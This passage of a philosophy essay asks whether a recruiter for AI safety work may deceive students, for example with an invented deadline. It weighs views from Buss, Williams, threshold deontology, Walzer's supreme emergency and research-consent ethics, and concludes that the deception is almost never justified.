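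Sarah Buss challenged this in 2005. She argued that manipulators normally rely on their targets to make a choice, so they haven't taken the choice away. She also argued that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless and some is valuable. Her main example is romance. Someone who waits a day to answer a message, so as not to seem too keen, is managing the other person's feelings, and few people would want a courtship with none of this in it.

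Defenders of autonomy can reply that it includes being able to achieve your own ends, which false beliefs make harder. If the student wanted two weeks to compare the fellowship with a medical degree, the invented deadline made it harder for him to get what he wanted. They can also say that the manipulation people welcome in romance isn't the wrongful kind. A student who asks for career advice hasn't agreed to be manipulated in that way. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan thinks autonomy is less central to small-scale personal relationships, although it still sets important limits on them. She suggests that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of the particular relationship, which would explain why bluffing is acceptable in poker but not in career advice.

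Buss seems right that an appeal to autonomy doesn't fully explain the wrong. But this does little to excuse the recruiter, because Buss accepts that we are sometimes obliged not to manipulate people and denies only that the value of autonomy has much to do with that obligation. Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. The student's complaint may then simply be that the recruiter lied to him about something important, which doesn't depend on a theory of autonomy.

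### When the recruit is glad

His gratitude matters, because if he had come to hate the work, the recruiter would have harmed him as well as deceived him. But her recruiting may have produced the gratitude. Over five years, the field has given him most of his friends, his salary and his idea of a life well spent, and he uses that idea to judge whether she was right to rush him. If he had gone to medical school, he might now be just as glad to be a doctor. Suppose eight in ten recruits are glad they joined, and eight in ten would have been glad of whatever else they had done. Then their gladness is no evidence that rushing them improved their lives.

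People also change their minds more than once. Dave Banerjee, the former Columbia organiser, left his EA retreat convinced about AI safety but later felt duped. His later judgement seems to deserve more weight, because by then he had read some of the criticisms. But disillusioned people can also pick up their opinions from new friends, so the latest judgement isn't always the best.

A recruit's endorsement is better evidence if he knows exactly what the recruiter did, has friends and job prospects outside the field, and approves of her method as well as the result. The student in the example doesn't know about the trick. If the recruiter confessed, and he laughed and said that he would otherwise have dithered for a year, his endorsement would be about as strong as endorsements get. Still, he may only be forgiving her, and people forgive things that were wrong. His approval would also come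 five years too late to help her decide. At the time, she could only predict that he would approve, and a recruiter who is sure of her cause can predict that about almost anyone.

### Williams's kind of integrity

In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams used "integrity" to mean the connection between what a person does and the projects and convictions he cares about most, rather than the trustworthiness that Paul Christiano tries to practise. Williams's example is George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George strongly opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job and the weapons will probably arrive sooner. Utilitarianism seems to require George to accept. Williams thought this was a mistake, because it would require him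 to set aside his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans change the utilitarian calculation.

This kind of integrity doesn't require honesty. A swindler who lives for swindling has it, and George could lose it by taking the job even if he were entirely honest about how much he hates the work.

A recruiter is in George's position when her colleagues tell her that somebody pushier will run the retreat if she won't. If she cares deeply about dealing honestly with people, Williams gives her a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on whether the tricks would work. He didn't think such reasons were always decisive. In his other well-known example, a captain will shoot twenty captives unless a visitor called Jim shoots one of them, and Williams thought Jim should probably do it. The objection also doesn't restrain a recruiter whose deepest commitment is to preventing extinction and who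 doesn't mind lying. She can deceive the student without compromising her integrity, so he needs protection that doesn't depend on her character.

Williams's objection also applies to what the recruiter asks the student to give up. Suppose he has spent ten years becoming a cellist. Philosophers influenced by Williams argue that we don't have to do as much good as possible, because morality has to leave room for our own projects. In *Consequentialism, Integrity, and Ordinary Morality*, Rajczi (2009) calls this the Integrity Explanation and argues that it can't justify a broad permission to stop helping others and do whatever harmless thing we like. If so, the cellist presumably has a better answer to the recruiter than a student who is drifting into a consulting job he doesn't care about. She can tell either of them openly that she thinks he should change course.

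The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks integrity can justify permissions to pursue our own projects, but not constraints on what we do to other people. If he's right, integrity can explain why the cellist may say no, but we need something else, such as Kant's principle, to explain why the recruiter mustn't trick him into saying yes.

### How bad things have to get

Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". On this view, no catastrophe would permit the invented deadline. Most people find this too strict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a captured terrorist has hidden a bomb in a city, and an FBI interrogator manipulates her into revealing where it is. It's hard to believe the interrogator acts wrongly on balance.

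Philosophers describe such exceptions in two ways. Some think manipulation is always wrong "pro tanto", meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, Irving should use an honest method if he has one that works. Others think there is only a presumption against manipulation, which disappears completely in a case like Tonya's, so Irving has no moral reason even to prefer honesty. A recruiter can at most say that something outweighs the wrong of manipulating a student. She can't easily claim that the presumption has disappeared, because the student hasn't hidden a bomb or done anything else to lose its protection.

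Threshold deontology is the view that moral constraints hold until the harm to be averted passes some very high level. Michael Moore defended it in 1989. Alexander (2020) explains in *Deontology at the Threshold* that, on Moore's view, you may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but torture becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, once the number is large enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* distinguishes fixed thresholds from sliding ones, which are lower for lesser wrongs. It takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. A sliding threshold helps the recruiter, because inventing a deadline is far less serious than torture.

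Some philosophers think the permission to pursue your own projects also lapses when enough is at stake. If a cellist were the only person who could prevent extinction, he should presumably stop playing and help. But even if he had a duty to help, it wouldn't follow that others may deceive him into helping.

Nobody has found a good way to say where the threshold is. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* uses the example of terrorists who will kill their hostages unless you murder somebody. Most philosophers who believe in thresholds think the murder is wrong if it saves one hostage. Suppose they also think it is permissible if it saves 400. Then it seems the murder must become permissible at some number in between, but what could make 27 enough when 26 is too few? Saying that a wise person would use judgement doesn't help unless there is something to base the judgement on.

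The paper contrasts this with a driver who breaks the speed limit to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. Speed limits exist to protect life, and he breaks one for the same reason, so people can at least compare the risks. But the wrongness of murder isn't supposed to come from its consequences, so it's hard to see how any number of lives could be weighed against it. Thresholds also have strange effects. If you are one life short of the threshold, it may seem permissible to endanger another person so that you can then kill somebody to save them all.

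A recruiter who is just short of the threshold can reach it without putting anyone in danger. She can raise her estimate of the risk from AI, and nobody can check that estimate.

The missing number may not matter much to Irving, since a whole city is probably above any reasonable threshold. It matters more to the recruiter, because by the invented figures used earlier, pressing her student has only about a one in a billion chance of saving everybody, which is worth about ten lives in expectation. If such small chances count towards the threshold, it rules out little. A one in a million chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, so someone who set the threshold for torture at 1,000 lives would have to allow torturing an innocent person for it. Few people drawn to threshold deontology would accept that. They probably have in mind a disaster that is likely to happen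 and an act that is likely to stop it.

### Supreme emergency

Michael Walzer's account of "supreme emergency" in war includes conditions of this kind. *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (Primoratz, 2011) describes Walzer's main example. In early 1942 Britain feared a defeat that would have left the Nazis ruling most of Europe, and Churchill's government bombed German civilians. Walzer thought the bombing was justified at first because the threat was imminent, a Nazi victory would have been a moral catastrophe, and Britain had no other hope of preventing it, but he still called it a crime. He thought most of the bombing lacked this justification, since it continued almost to the end of the war, long after Germany had stopped looking likely to win.

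Killing civilians is far worse than inventing a deadline, so a recruiter would need only a much weaker excuse. But Walzer's argument is still useful because the size of the catastrophe is only one of his conditions. Human extinction would meet that condition if anything could, but the recruiter would still have to show that extinction is imminent and that she has no other way to help prevent it.

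The philosopher Brian Orend thinks that leaders in such an emergency do wrong but may have an excuse. He compares them to a man who grabs a bystander as a shield because he is terrified of a murderer. Primoratz replies that governments decide to bomb cities in committees, which have time to consider alternatives and would send anyone behaving like a frightened animal out of the room. Recruiters usually have time too, so an organiser who draws up an overfilled timetable in March for a June retreat can't use panic as an excuse.

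Primoratz finds even Walzer's view vague and too permissive, and argues for one that makes the deliberate killing of civilians "almost absolutely wrong".

The exemption Walzer set out in *Just and Unjust Wars* raises a further difficulty for anyone who wants to borrow it, because our enemies might be able to use it too. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether the exemption is neutral in this way. A recruiter for an AI company might sincerely believe that slowing AI down would let a dictatorship take over the world. If the size of a feared catastrophe permits an AI safety recruiter to lie to a student, it also permits the company's recruiter to lie to that student. The student would then have no good reason to believe either recruiter.

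### Three conditions

An emergency exception for recruiters should require that the danger is near, that the method would probably avert it, and that no honest method would do nearly as well. The second condition is stricter than Walzer's, since he asks only that leaders have some hope of success. Without it, the exception would cover methods that are unlikely to work, as long as the stakes were high enough. The table applies the three conditions to invented cases.

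| Case | Is the danger near? | Would deception probably avert it? | Would honesty do nearly as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gunman asks which way his victim ran | Yes, seconds away | Yes, if he believes the lie | No |
| An engineer is about to release a model that her colleague has good evidence is dangerous | Yes, hours away | Perhaps, for a while | Often, if he can show her the evidence |
| A student is hesitating over a fellowship | Nobody knows | No, the chance is minute | Usually |

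Lying to the gunman meets all three conditions, and he has also given up any claim to an honest answer. The engineer's case could meet them if she refused to look at the evidence and nobody else could stop the release. So the exception could one day apply to somebody who works on AI.

The student's case fails at several points. If the catastrophe is only months away, he probably can't learn enough in time to help. If he has three years to learn, he also has two weeks to think, which is little more than 1% of that time. Some recruits are already experienced and could help this month, so for them the danger might be near enough to suspend the recruiter's duties. But even an excellent engineer is unlikely to be the one person whose decision prevents extinction.

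Testing the last condition requires numbers that recruiters could collect. If 10 students in 100 accept an honest invitation and 12 accept one with an invented deadline, the honest invitation works nearly as well. If only 2 accept the honest invitation, it works much worse on these students, but the recruiter could still offer them a paid trial week, introduce them to a researcher, or invite other students, since the field has no shortage of willing beginners. An experienced research manager is more likely to be irreplaceable, but she can offer him more money, explain how badly the field needs him, and ask again in six months.

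Walzer argued that the United States should at least have tried negotiating with Japan before dropping the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Similarly, a recruiter who hasn't tried asking honestly doesn't know that deception is necessary.

Doctors who recruit volunteers for medical research are in a position closer to hers, because their studies may also save lives. *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013) argues that there is always a moral reason against manipulating people, and that deceiving them about facts relevant to their decision makes their consent invalid. By that standard, the student's yes on Friday probably wasn't valid consent. Mandava and Millum think other kinds of manipulation can be permissible, but only if the result is valuable enough and couldn't be achieved by a less wrongful method. For example, researchers in part of northern Ghana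 couldn't work without the approval of local chiefs, and some people might then enrol out of deference to the chiefs. Mandava and Millum think an important enough study could justify seeking that approval anyway.

Mandava and Millum are less forgiving of their invented Dr Khan, who is short of patients for a trial of a blood pressure drug. A colleague advises him to put on his white coat, make the patients wait, and ask them from behind his desk, because patients don't like to say no to doctors. Mandava and Millum doubt that the trial is important enough to justify these tricks, or that it depends on them. They add that if joining would greatly benefit the patients, telling them so should be enough. Likewise, a recruiter who thinks the case for AI safety is overwhelming should expect an honest explanation to persuade a fair number of students.

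### When small contributions add up

The recruiter can object that the second condition is unfair to her, because almost nobody prevents a large disaster alone. If a thousand recruiters each press a hundred students, and each student cuts the risk by one in a billion, together they cut it by one in 10,000. That saves 800,000 lives in expectation, before subtracting any damage, so it would be a mistake to dismiss each student's contribution as too small to matter.

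But the same policy also deceives up to 100,000 students. Each of them has a complaint, and the others' contributions don't remove it. A charity that needs a million small donations has a good reason to ask a million people for money, but it has no right to steal from them, even if none of them would miss the money. And if small contributions add up, so do those of students who were recruited honestly.

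Conscription is a harder case for her critics. Many people think a country under attack may force its citizens to fight, although no single soldier is likely to decide the war. If so, a large enough emergency can sometimes justify making people contribute against their will. But a conscript knows what the state is doing to him, so he can argue in public that the law is unjust, and he may be able to claim an exemption. A student who believes a false deadline doesn't know he is being deceived, so he can't object. If AI ever became dangerous enough to justify conscripting researchers, governments could debate that openly, and the danger still wouldn't entitle a campus organiser to deceive people.

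### Asking a nineteen-year-old

University students are mostly adults, and it would be disrespectful to treat them as too young to hear about extinction or to change their plans. But many of them have never had a full-time job, and some depend on the organiser for friends, references or money. This gives her influence over them even if she doesn't want it.

Mandava and Millum discuss a similar influence in medical research, where some mothers in the Gambia said they had enrolled their children in a vaccine trial partly because they saw other mothers joining. Researchers who used this knowledge to pick enthusiastic mothers to speak first would be manipulating the rest, although those mothers could still refuse and their consent could still be valid. An organiser who gathers ten keen members around a hesitant student before she asks him for an answer is doing much the same. Mandava and Millum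 would object if she lured him to a meeting with a false promise of free cake, but not if she simply asked him at a meeting he was already attending, even if he would find it awkward to refuse.

Recruiters may sometimes rely on a student's trust. A student takes a sensible shortcut when he trusts an adviser with a good record, as long as she is giving him the kind of advice that earned her that record. She would abuse his trust if she used it to fill a place she doubted would suit him.

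Fully informing a student about the risk, the experts' doubts and his job prospects is a large part of recruiting him responsibly, but it isn't always enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rich man who offers to pay for a poor woman's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer and nobody threatens her, but many people think he would still be merely using her. No student group asks for anything like that, but a student who depends on one organisation for his rent, wages and friends may knowingly agree to things it shouldn't ask of him.

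That is why the recruit also needs time and an easy way out. The recruiter can give him two weeks away from the group and suggest he talk to someone who thinks he should refuse. If he wants to try the work, she can help him take a leave of absence instead of dropping out. If he says no, or leaves after a month, she should write him the same reference and still invite him to dinner.
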